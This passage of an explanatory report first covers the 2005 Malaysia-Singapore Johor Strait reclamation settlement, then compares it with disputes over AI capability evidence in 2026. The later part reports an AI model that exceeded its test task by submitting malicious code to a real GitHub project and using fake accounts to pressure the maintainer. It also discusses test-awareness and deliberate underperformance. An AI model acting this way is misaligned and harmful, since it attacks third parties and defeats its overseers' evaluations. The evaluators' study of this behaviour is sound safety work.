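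Singapore had also claimed in 2003 that its works had no significant impact on Malaysia, but this claim had less support. The experts found up to 17 measurable effects and considered them serious enough to recommend changing part of the shoreline. A lawyer could still argue that "moderate" effects are not "significant", and the arbitrators never ruled on the point. However, Singapore had studied the project for years and considered itself under no duty to consult Malaysia, yet it had missed a change to the shoreline that it later accepted without difficulty.

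## The 2005 settlement and how it has held since

The experts' report gave Malaysia and Singapore a list of remedies. Officials still had to agree on deadlines, who would pay, and how each side would learn what the other was doing in the strait. They signed an agreement less than six months after the report.

### From the report to the award

The two delegations first met in Singapore on 22 and 23 December 2004, starting on the day the experts presented their findings. They met again on 7 and 8 January 2005 at the Malaysian embassy in The Hague, where the arbitrators were due to receive both governments on 10 January. On 9 January the delegations concluded an agreement *ad referendum*, which meant the negotiators had settled the text but their governments still had to approve it. The next day the two agents, Ahmad Fuzi and Tommy Koh, took turns reading a joint statement to the arbitrators,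 as Koh and Lin recall. The arbitrators decided to take no further action for the moment, according to a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as their registry.

The governments announced the deal on 14 January, according to the Malaysian news site Malaysiakini's *M'sia, S'pore reach compromise on reclamation dispute* (2005). They gave no details, but S. Jayakumar, by then Singapore's deputy prime minister, called the draft "fair" and "balanced" the next day (The Straits Times, 2005).

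The arbitrators heard on 10 January that Malaysia's approval would come within a month. Instead, Malaysia asked for a third round of talks, which took place in Singapore on 7 and 8 February, and the two agents did not sign until 26 April. Koh and Lin do not explain what Malaysia wanted from the extra round.

The Singapore Government's copy of the January joint statement shows that Singapore had proposed turning the agreement into an arbitral award and that Malaysia had accepted this in principle. The governments asked the arbitrators to do so on 18 May. On 1 September 2005 the five arbitrators issued an award on agreed terms, a short history of the case with the settlement attached. They ordered each state to pay its own costs and half of the tribunal's expenses. They did not rule on whether Singapore had broken UNCLOS.

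The award gave the settlement more legal weight than a signed agreement alone would have had. An award under Annex VII is final, and either party can return to the tribunal if they disagree about how to carry it out. Malaysia had given up its lawsuit, but it could go back to The Hague if Singapore broke its promises.

### The terms

The settlement has sixteen clauses. The Permanent Court of Arbitration published them with the award, and the main obligations are these.

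| Subject | Obligation | Deadline or amount | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoreline of Area D | Singapore changes the final design to include the bite and the nose | No separate date | None |
| Depth of the bite | Singapore dredges to keep it at 12 metres below Chart Datum | No end date | "As is necessary" |
| Changi Finger | Singapore rounds it off, with a temporary or permanent structure | Before it completes the south-western bank of Area D | Up to 12 months later if the work is impractical or would cost significantly more |
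| Steel sheet piles on the eastern side of Area D | Singapore replaces them with the stone revetment | As soon as practicable, and within 70 months | "Subject to the availability of resources" |
| Jetty at Tanjung Belungkor | Singapore pays for protection against scour | S$300,000 | None |
| Jetty at Pularek | Malaysia pays for protection against scour | The full cost | None |
| Fishermen | Singapore pays Malaysia, which distributes the money | RM 374,400 | Counts as full compensation |
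| Monitoring | Both states monitor water quality, ecology and morphology (the shape of the seabed and shore) | No date | They address adverse effects "if necessary" |

The promise to change the shoreline, which looks firm, concerns the design. Singapore's deadline for building along the new line comes only from the much weaker clause on the sheet piles, which states that Singapore "intends" to replace them. The 70 months, counted from the day of signature, ended in late February 2011, but Singapore could miss that date without breaking the agreement if it lacked resources. It had to "endeavour" to start with the bite. The deadline for Changi Finger also depended on Singapore's own progress, because it was tied to the completion of another part of Area D.

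The resources needed were mainly sand. Indonesia, Singapore's principal supplier, had banned sand exports to Singapore in 2003, according to a US embassy cable that the news site Scoop republished as *Singapore and Malaysia Sign Land Reclamation*. The embassy therefore doubted that the project would resume quickly. On the day of the signing, a Reuters journalist asked where the sand would come from. According to the transcript from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Cheong Koon Hean did not name a source but answered that Singapore would do its best to finish in time, although the agreement made this subject to the availability of resources. An official at her ministry told the embassy that finding material was up to the contractors.

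Malaysia would have borne most of the harm from a delay. Until Singapore moved the edge, the currents would stay fast and the steel wall would keep reflecting waves. The fishermen were especially exposed, because their lump sum covered only the losses expected before the bite was finished, and the agreement gave them nothing more if Singapore finished late. The payment came to RM 5,200 each for 72 people, which India Environment Portal's *Amicably settled* (2005) converts to about US$1,369.

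Two further clauses became important later. One requires each government to keep secret any documents and data it receives from the other through the joint committees. The other leaves the maritime boundary to "amicable negotiations", without giving up either government's right to use other peaceful means. This set aside Malaysia's oldest complaint, about Point 20 off Tuas. Koh told journalists that the delegations had decided not to address it in these talks.

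### Findings and bargains

The agreement describes all the physical works and payments as carrying out the experts' recommendations. That is fair for the works, because the experts had proposed the new outline, the rounded spur and the stone slope, and the governments did not change the engineering.

The financial terms show more signs of bargaining. Although the experts had found that parts of both jetties were damaged before the reclamation began, Singapore paid the whole agreed cost at one jetty and Malaysia the whole cost at the other. Engineers apportioning the damage would have been unlikely to reach that split. It looks like a sensible trade, since calculating a precise division could have cost more than the S$300,000 at stake. Singapore also proposed the formula for the fishermen's payment, despite Cheong's doubts about the evidence.

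The joint committees were a political addition, and the agreement lists them separately from the recommendations. The governments widened the remit of an existing body, the Malaysia-Singapore Joint Committee on the Environment, to cover the strait. They referred shipping questions to regular meetings between the two port authorities and made an official of Malaysia's federal marine department a co-chair. Each government must also report regularly on its progress with the remedies.

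Malaysia now had a standing forum for raising concerns, which was probably worth more to it than the payments, since in 2002 it could not get a meeting without first producing evidence. But in that forum the two states only have to exchange information and discuss it. No clause requires either state to give notice before starting a new project, to wait for an assessment, or to accept outside experts if the two sides interpret the data differently. The Group of Experts had finished its work in December 2004, and the agreement did not create a replacement for the group.

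The embassy's cable lists one Malaysian concession that is not in the agreement, the right for Singapore to reclaim as much land as it needed within its territorial waters. Malaysia ended its lawsuit over two projects, but the agreement does not give Singapore general permission for future ones.

### Why the governments settled

Yeo told Singapore's parliament that the main factor was the experts' unanimous conclusion that the works would cause no major impact. In *International Law and the Peaceful Resolution of Disputes*, Koh (2010) argued more generally that negotiations often stall because the parties cannot agree on the facts, and that Malaysia and Singapore could negotiate once they had accepted the facts in this case.

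The report changed what each side could hope to win. To persuade the arbitrators of serious harm, Malaysia would have had to contradict a report signed by the two professors it had appointed. Singapore's own two appointees wanted to alter the shoreline it would have had to defend. This is a strong explanation for the environmental part of the settlement, but it does not explain why Malaysia also dropped its claim that Singapore had breached its duties to assess the works and consult its neighbour. The experts had no mandate to decide that claim, and their report arguably strengthened it by finding measurable effects in waters Singapore had not studied. Malaysia may have dropped the claim in exchange for the new committees.

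Politics may also explain the settlement. Malaysiakini's *M'sia, S'pore welcome new era of warm ties after landmark agreement* describes the reclamation talks as deadlocked under Mahathir Mohamad in 2002 and credits the more diplomatic style of his successor, Abdullah Badawi. Koh and Lin write that it is "not certain" the case would have settled amicably if Mahathir had still been in office. Yeo told parliament that attitudes had shifted on both sides.

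But warmer relations alone cannot have been enough, because they did not settle the other disputes. On the eve of the signing, Malaysiakini's *M'sia, S'pore agreement hailed as 'positive sign'* listed several that remained open, including military access to Malaysian airspace and the future of Malaysian railway land in Singapore. The two governments were still discussing the price of water in December 2025. Reclamation was the first of their major disputes to be resolved, and the one in which a court had made them study the facts together. The comparison is rough, since some of the other disputes were about money or sovereignty and raised no technical question for experts.

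Yeo also pointed out that the payments were very small compared with the cost of a full arbitration. At the exchange rates in the embassy's cable, Singapore paid about S$460,000 for the jetty and the fishermen, less than 6 per cent of the S$8 million the joint study cost. This helps to explain why Singapore did not fight over evidence it found weak. But Yeo's comparison leaves out the larger expense of reshaping Area D and dredging the bite indefinitely, for which he gave no figure. It also helped that the design of Area D was not yet final. If Singapore had already built the revetment, it might have found the same recommendation much harder to accept.

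The date of the conference with the arbitrators seems to have determined when the two sides settled. Koh and Lin thought it useful that the delegations met just before they had to appear, because this put pressure on them to settle. The dates support this, since the negotiators agreed on a text on the last possible day, and approval, which was expected to take one month, took three and a half months once the conference was over. The deadline could work only because the two sides were already close. In August 2003, the approaching appointment of the same tribunal had not led to a compromise.

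### How Malaysians received it

Malaysia's ministers welcomed the agreement. Syed Hamid Albar, the foreign minister, called it a milestone in relations with Singapore. Najib Razak, the deputy prime minister, was a little more restrained. He called it "a positive sign" and said it had not been easy. In the Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Press Statement on the Case concerning Land Reclamation by Singapore* (2005), both governments described the result as fair and balanced.

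Not every Malaysian agreed. A blogger reposted Koh and Lin's article in 2009 under a sour heading to the effect that it was no wonder Singapore won so often. One blogger is poor evidence of public opinion, but the reaction is understandable. Koh and Lin call the Order a victory for Singapore, and advise Singaporean negotiators to understand the Malay "cultural box" and not to expect their counterparts to be as efficiency-driven as they are.

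Singapore got the larger share of what it wanted, because it kept building throughout and finished with nearly all its planned land. Malaysia had told the judges in 2003 that it claimed no veto over the works, and by that standard it did fairly well, obtaining a changed shoreline and a permanent forum. But it did not win its original request to stop the dredging.

### Did Singapore build the new shoreline?

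The stone revetment along the new line was due by early 2011. It is unclear whether Singapore met that date, or whether it built the bite and the nose as the chart shows them. The long statement the two prime ministers issued in December 2025 covers reclamation in the strait but does not mention Area D. Area D is also absent from the September 2025 reports on a newer project at Tekong, for which Singapore's housing board and water agency answered journalists' questions.

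A satellite image could settle part of this by showing where the edge now runs, but checking whether the bite is still 12 metres deep takes a survey by boat. Under the confidentiality clause, Malaysia could receive Singapore's soundings every year and still be unable to publish them.

Malaysia does not appear to have gone back to the arbitrators, which suggests that it was reasonably content or at least saw no breach worth disputing. This is weak evidence of completion, though, because the clause on resources would have excused a long delay.

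Sand remained scarce. Cambodia permanently banned exports in 2017, and Malaysia revived its own ban in 2018. Singapore turned to a different technique at the north-western tip of Tekong. *800ha reclaimed at Pulau Tekong using poldering method* (2025), a nature blog's reprint of press reports, describes how contractors built a 10-kilometre dyke and drained the water behind it. This left a polder, about 800 hectares of dry land some 1.2 metres below mean sea level. The method needed almost 50% less sand than ordinary reclamation would have. The contractors completed the main works at the end of 2024, and the army will use the land for training.

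The housing board said it had hired an independent consultant to study the polder's effects. It reported no significant change in nearby habitats, citing surveys that still found similar species, such as sea stars and sponges. This is weak evidence, because a species can lose most of its numbers and still appear on a list. The blogger, who surveys the nearest natural shore every year, wrote that it "seems to be dying slowly" and that much of it had become soft and silty. These observations cannot identify the cause either, and the shore has several sources of disturbance.

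The arrangement is similar to the one that caused trouble in 2002, in that the builder chooses the consultant and then announces the result. But Malaysia can now ask to see the work through a committee.

### What the environment committee monitors

The joint committee has kept meeting. In September 2018, the environment ministers listed joint monitoring of water quality in the strait among their areas of cooperation, according to Malaysia's environment ministry, MESTECC (2018). The committee met again on 26 November 2024, and the ministers undertook to continue the monitoring, according to the Singapore Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment's *Joint Press Statement for the 33rd Malaysia-Singapore Annual Exchange of Visits* (2024). They also agreed to keep sharing ecological information. Begum (2024), in *Malaysia, Singapore reaffirm joint efforts to protect marine life in Johor Strait*,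 named fish farming and land reclamation among the growing pressures on the water.

The most detailed recent account is in the Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *Joint Statement by PM Lawrence Wong and PM Dato' Seri Anwar Ibrahim* (2025). The committee's working group met in September 2025 to discuss vehicle emissions, chemical and oil spills and water quality, and to exchange information on the ecology and morphology of the strait. The prime ministers also noted exchanges of information on reclamation works and their possible cross-border effects. Twenty years after the settlement, officials were still discussing the subject it had assigned to them, and Singapore no longer required Malaysia to provide proof before discussing it.

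It is less certain how much the two governments measure together. The statement describes water quality monitoring as "joint", but mentions only an exchange of information for the seabed. The 2005 agreement allows this, since it refers to monitoring "their respective environments". But if each government surveys its own half at different times or by different methods, the exchange may not produce the matching measurements that were missing in 2003.

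The public statements list meetings and topics but give no measurements, so outsiders cannot check whether the remedies worked. For example, they cannot tell whether the current off Pularek has returned to within 10 per cent of its old speed, as the experts intended. Because Singapore published the experts' report, outsiders know far more about what the experts predicted than about what happened afterwards. Keeping the measurements secret may have made officials more willing to hand over awkward data.

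### Johor's own reclamation

Within ten years of the settlement, people in Singapore were worried about land reclamation on the Malaysian side. NTS Insight, a research series from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, warned that the large projects of Johor's Iskandar economic zone could pollute Singapore's coast, and called for joint efforts to protect the strait. In *The Singapore-Malaysia Land Reclamation Dispute, 2003*, the environmental lawyer Lye (2015) reported that nature groups feared damage to Singapore's shores. She argued for treating the Mandai mangroves in Singapore and the protected wetlands at Tanjung Piai and Sungai Pulai in Johor as one ecosystem.

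Forest City, a new town on reclaimed land off south-western Johor, near Tuas, is the best-known of the Malaysian projects. Work there destroyed about 10 hectares of seagrass, according to Eco-Business' *Life returns to a damaged seagrass meadow in Malaysia*. Malaysia's Department of Environment recognised the harm and ordered the developer, Country Garden Pacificview, to stop work, but by then the meadow was gone. The developer later brought in scientists from Universiti Putra Malaysia to restore it. Their study, *Seagrass assisted recovery and long-term monitoring in the Sungai Pulai estuary*, tracked seagrass species and water quality from 2015 to 2025.

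The order to stop work on Forest City came from a national regulator with power over the developer. The joint committee has no such power, and it could have passed on a warning only if one of the governments had given it one in time. The committee's papers are confidential, so it is not publicly known whether it discussed the project. The long-term scientific record of the meadow began after the damage, so it mainly shows the recovery.

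Unlike the Tekong works, Forest City did not lead to an international lawsuit or a joint expert study. The forum created in 2005 may have helped keep the matter from escalating. It is equally possible that Singapore, with its own reclamation projects under way, saw little advantage in a precedent that a neighbour could later use against it.

### The boundary off Tuas

The maritime boundary, which the negotiators had set aside, came back into dispute in late 2018, when both governments extended their port limits off Tuas into waters that the other claimed. Port limits mark the area in which a harbour authority controls shipping, so the overlap put government vessels from both countries in the same waters. According to a Malaysiakini timeline, nothing had come of the 2005 pledge to negotiate the boundary. The timeline also reports a Malaysian claim that Singapore had refused to talk. Singapore's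 High Commission denied this and said that Malaysia had never proposed negotiations, so each government was again waiting for the other to begin, much as in 2002.

On 14 March 2019 Malaysia and Singapore agreed to return to the earlier port limits, set up a committee on the boundary, and go to a third party if the committee failed. Mahathir was prime minister again by then, which weakens the idea that a settlement with Singapore depended on his absence. But he had agreed only to a process for settling the boundary, and it has been slow. In December 2025 the two prime ministers reported only that the committee was meeting more often.

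On 4 December 2026 the foreign ministers of Singapore and Malaysia signed an update to the 1995 treaty that fixes the agreed part of their boundary in the Johor Strait. The update converts 72 coordinates to the World Geodetic System 1984, the standard for modern navigation, without moving the line (Goh, 2026, *Singapore, Malaysia exchange pacts on territorial waters, nuclear safety at Leaders' Retreat*). A joint technical group, which the governments had agreed to create in November 2021, finished this work in July 2026. The waters off Tuas remain unresolved. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, spoke of some progress in narrowing the differences, while Malaysia's, Anwar Ibrahim, spoke of vast progress on Tuas (Ng and Yong, 2026, *Top leaders agree that S'pore, Malaysia should approach complex outstanding issues constructively*).

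The dispute off Tuas shows how narrow the 2005 settlement was. The joint committees were never meant to decide where the border ran, so the dispute does not mean they failed. Both governments could accept the experts' figure for a current without giving up a claim to territory.

The two countries still turn to joint studies. In December 2025 the prime ministers asked their aviation authorities to carry out one on air traffic, including flight procedures for two Singaporean airports, and at the 2026 meeting they raised the possibility of another on the yield of the Johor River. After a year, the aviation authorities had agreed on the scope of their study. In 2003 and 2004, under a court deadline and with arbitration pending, the same governments took 13 months to choose the experts, agree on the questions and receive the final report.

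## Disputed evidence about AI capabilities, 2025 to December 2026

The experts in the Johor Strait could measure a current without changing its speed, and either government could send a boat to check a reading. By contrast, an AI model may behave differently during a test, and often only its developer can repeat the test exactly. Both problems arose in 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American AI company Anthropic investigated the same incident and disagreed about part of what they found.

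### Why competent teams get different results

A capability evaluation measures a model together with the tasks, software tools, instructions, time limits and safety filters that the testers chose, so two teams could report very different results for the same model and both be right. For example, a test with the filters off shows the most a model can do, which matters if someone steals it, while a test with them on shows what an ordinary customer could get from it.

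Testers' effort matters as much as their set-up. If a model solves a hard task in 5 per cent of attempts, a team that allows one attempt will usually record a failure and probably report that the model cannot do the task. A team that allows 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a team that allows 100 is almost certain to see one. A team that sees a success will probably report that the model can do the task, and it has the better evidence, because a genuine success proves the ability, whereas a failure shows only that those testers did not bring it out.

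When the sample is small, two teams can also reach different conclusions by chance alone. Suppose a trigger applies once a model solves half of a certain class of tasks. If the model's true success rate is exactly 50 per cent, a test of 40 tasks will usually give a score between 35 and 65 per cent. Two governments could run identical tests, and one could announce that the model had reached the trigger while the other announced that it had not.

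Models also sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, explain that this can bias a result in either direction. Testers overestimate the danger if a model breaks rules only because it treats its surroundings as a simulation, and underestimate it if the model keeps rules only because it recognises a test of its good behaviour. AISI researchers had already listed this problem as a limitation in April, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). A model might also perform below its ability, for instance because its training rewarded looking weak in a dangerous field. Testers cannot distinguish this from real inability by the score alone.

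Anyone with enough hardware can rerun a test on a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public. With a closed model, the developer decides who gets access, which filters apply, and whether testers see the model's full reasoning or only a summary. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company did not release to the general public, were disputed in 2026. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence, which is useful but no substitute for running the model.

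### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026 AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It had run seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, models had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

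In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI was partly responsible for what happened. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both common practice in such tests. In some runs, its instructions also mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. The institute acknowledged that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", but said it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

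Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35 per cent. This range assumes the runs were independent, which they were not entirely, because one agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

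### Two investigations of the same record

Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses on 23 October. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their reports are not fully independent. Both also had a stake in the findings, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had designed the test.

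| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full transcripts and full reasoning of the models it tested, but little information about their training | Full transcripts, its own training records and an unreleased research model |
| Method | Edited the summary of earlier work from which a model resumed the task; also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios | Replayed the transcript from early, middle and late points, sometimes with edits |
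| Mythos 5 | Kept attacking in every sample after 16 edits; tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs in the new scenarios | Began the attack in 83% of early replays, but in 13% after an edit about possible harm |
| Newer Anthropic models | Attacked much less in the new scenarios, possibly because they recognised the test | Began the attack in 0 to 13% of replays, possibly because of better training |

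Anthropic's replay figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news summary of its analysis.

AISI's main experiment used the summaries that software routinely creates when a model's record of its work on a long task grows too long. The model then continues from the summary. The researchers stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added facts to the summary showing that the maintainer and the internet were real. A simulator supplied all the responses from then on, so nobody was at risk.

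The researchers either let the model resume the task from the edited summary or, in separate runs, asked it questions. With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued the attack in three of 25 samples.

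AISI and Anthropic got different results, probably because their experiments began at different points in the attack. AISI found that evidence of a real victim made almost no difference to Mythos 5's actions, whereas in Anthropic's early replays a note about possible harm prevented most of the attacks. AISI resumed the task when the attack was already prepared. Anthropic's results were close to AISI's in replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, where Mythos 5 stopped on its own only 2 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent when edits made clear that the developers were real. The teams also edited different things, since Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning rather than a summary of the facts.

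The results of AISI's own tests differed just as much. In the 100 new scenarios, Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. When the same researchers placed these three models in the middle of the July incident, all three frequently continued the attack. A government that had seen only one of the two tests could have judged the models nearly harmless or plainly dangerous, depending on which one it saw. Opus 4.8's rate of 8 per cent in the new scenarios is uncertain because the model often ran out of room for its working record, and a longer test might have produced more attacks.

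The wording of the question also affected the results. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where, in the separate question runs, they answered that an attack would hurt real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

The teams also explained the failure differently. Anthropic suggested "momentum", meaning that an attack is hard to stop once it is under way, while AISI suggested "motivated reasoning". AISI listed 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers, such as inferring that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants. All the invalid arguments it found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less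 capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The two hypotheses are compatible, and neither team proved its own. AISI noted that it lacked the training information needed for a firm explanation.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the disagreement was over why newer Anthropic models behaved better. Anthropic thought improved training might have helped. AISI would not attribute the change to training, because the newer models also recognised the exercise as a test of their behaviour far more often than Mythos 5, which had raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. AISI's caution is justified, since either explanation would account for the fall in attacks. Anthropic's training records might help to separate the two, but outsiders would have to trust its reading of them.

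AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). In the October study, the model tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of runs, but in 89 per cent it also stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It may therefore have recognised that it was attacking a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because some models have also said they were in a simulation during real use.

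Anthropic also said that the safeguards on Fable 5, its publicly released model, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. The July runs cannot test this claim because AISI had switched such filters off.

Both organisations have turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. AISI is giving it the transcripts for an independent review. Anthropic had already agreed to a METR review of four earlier incidents, with access to transcripts and staff over eight weeks. This is the nearest existing arrangement to a joint expert study, because both organisations accept the reviewer and neither controls its conclusions. But everyone agrees that Mythos 5 can create fake accounts and write malicious code, so the dispute is about what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. The two organisations were also already cooperating, which two rival governments might not be.

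### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, in fields including software engineering and cybersecurity. The trade publication GovConExec reported that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

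DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so a comparison of the two partly measures seven months of progress. CAISI mostly avoided this problem by also including DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August. But in NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The benchmark scores may be sound, but a Chinese official reading that statement would have had good reason to doubt that the tester was neutral.

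CAISI tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI found V4 to be the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the leading American models.

A lag given in months is less exact than it sounds. Evaluators usually calculate it by combining many test scores and finding when the leading models first reached the same total. Suppose the leaders gain 12 points a year on such a scale. A model 8 points behind then trails by eight months, but a different selection of tests that moved its score by 3 points would change the lag to five or eleven months. A combined score may also matter little for a trigger, because a model can be well behind on average and still have reached the level that counts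 in one dangerous field.

DeepSeek does not appear to have answered either evaluation with a technical study. It publishes scores when it releases a model, but it chooses and sets up those tests itself. A Chinese laboratory could reply by repeating CAISI's tests on V4, whose weights are public, and looking for mistakes. The results for US models would be harder to check, because most of the leading ones are closed and the laboratory would depend on their developers for anything beyond the public version. In this respect, CAISI's studies resemble those that Malaysia and Singapore commissioned before their hearing, when each government could measure only on its own side.

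In July 2026 the US institute CAISI and the UK's AISI jointly examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that two governments can test a named model together within weeks. A second institute can catch errors the first has missed. But the two governments are allies, and the Chinese government had no part in choosing the testers or the tasks.

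### The evidence behind the June 2026 export controls

On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers.

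There is little public evidence for this action. The government did not publish Lutnick's letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said officials were concerned about a reported jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safety controls. The letter gave no details of the method, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

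Officials may have had good evidence that they could not publish because others could misuse a working jailbreak, but they could have shown it to Anthropic in confidence. A jailbreak is one of the easier claims about a model to check, because someone with the method can try it within hours. Without the details, Anthropic was in roughly the position Singapore had complained of in 2002, when Malaysia alleged damage without specifying it, although Malaysia, unlike the officials, could not stop the work it objected to.

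Commerce withdrew the controls 18 days later. The week before, it had let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter of 30 June in which Lutnick told the company it no longer needed a licence. He explained publicly that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks" the models now presented, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaches someone who should not have it, which is a different problem from a fault in the model's safeguards. The department does not appear to have published test results for either decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic fixed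 something, the first assessment was wrong, or officials accepted the risk.

### Who could study a model jointly today

Three international bodies already bring together AI experts from many countries.

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Access to models | Findings about a named model |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Each government staffs its own institute | Public weights, or whatever an institute agrees with a developer | Members can publish them, but nobody has to accept them |
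| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | No right of access | It can discuss published results, but has no mandate to test models |
| International AI Safety Report | Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, leads the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | No right of access | It can cite published results, but does no testing |

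The network began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union, and in December 2025 it adopted a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation. Its members have the practical skills for a joint study. In 2025 they ran joint tests on the same models in several languages, mainly to compare and improve their methods. Such tests can show how much of a disagreement comes from how the tests were set up. But China was not a founding member, so in a dispute between Washington and Beijing the network would look like one side's experts.

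The UN panel has a much broader membership. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research and publish an annual summary that may inform policy but not prescribe it. Their remit excludes military matters, which could rule out some capabilities rival governments would care about most. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026.

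Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, published the first International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States and China both nominated advisers for the first. The report is the better precedent for getting experts from rival countries to discuss a common text, but its writers rely on published work, so they cannot assess test results that developers keep private.

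The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the three. Under article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and request access to the model, including its source code. These are a regulator's powers over companies that supply the European market, so two governments in dispute could not invoke them.

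### No treaty trigger and no court

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force requires a state to halt or limit training once a model reaches a given capability. Governments therefore have no treaty threshold to dispute, and no court is responsible for deciding whether a model has reached one.

A government also could not easily obtain a joint study from an existing court. The International Court of Justice may commission an expert inquiry under article 50 of its statute, but only in a case over which it has jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given such acceptance. A case between them would need the consent of both, either in a treaty that covered the dispute or in an agreement made for that case. Malaysia did not have to ask for Singapore's consent in 2003 because both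 had accepted compulsory procedures when they joined UNCLOS.

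## How a joint study order could work in an AI capability dispute

A treaty that creates a trigger could also empower a court to order a joint study, so that neither government would have to consent once a dispute had begun. People who draft AI agreements have mostly worked on how to detect violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, lists a dispute-resolution institution as part of any such agreement but analyses only the technical means of checking compliance.

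### What existing proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, contains one of the more detailed dispute clauses. Under this draft, a state that suspects another of a violation notifies it, and the accused state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this does not resolve the concern, the matter goes to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council can ask the treaty's technical body to gather documents and hold closed technical sessions. It can also send inspectors approved by both the accuser and the accused, and the inspected state must admit them within 24 hours. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute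 Resolution*, a commentary on the clause, it follows the Chemical Weapons Convention but halves the convention's ten-day limit for an answer because digital developments spread so quickly.

The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so an accused state with a seat on it could block an inspection. The draft mainly limits the amount of computing used in training, which inspectors can count. The technical body may test what models can do, but it would use the results to decide whether to change those limits.

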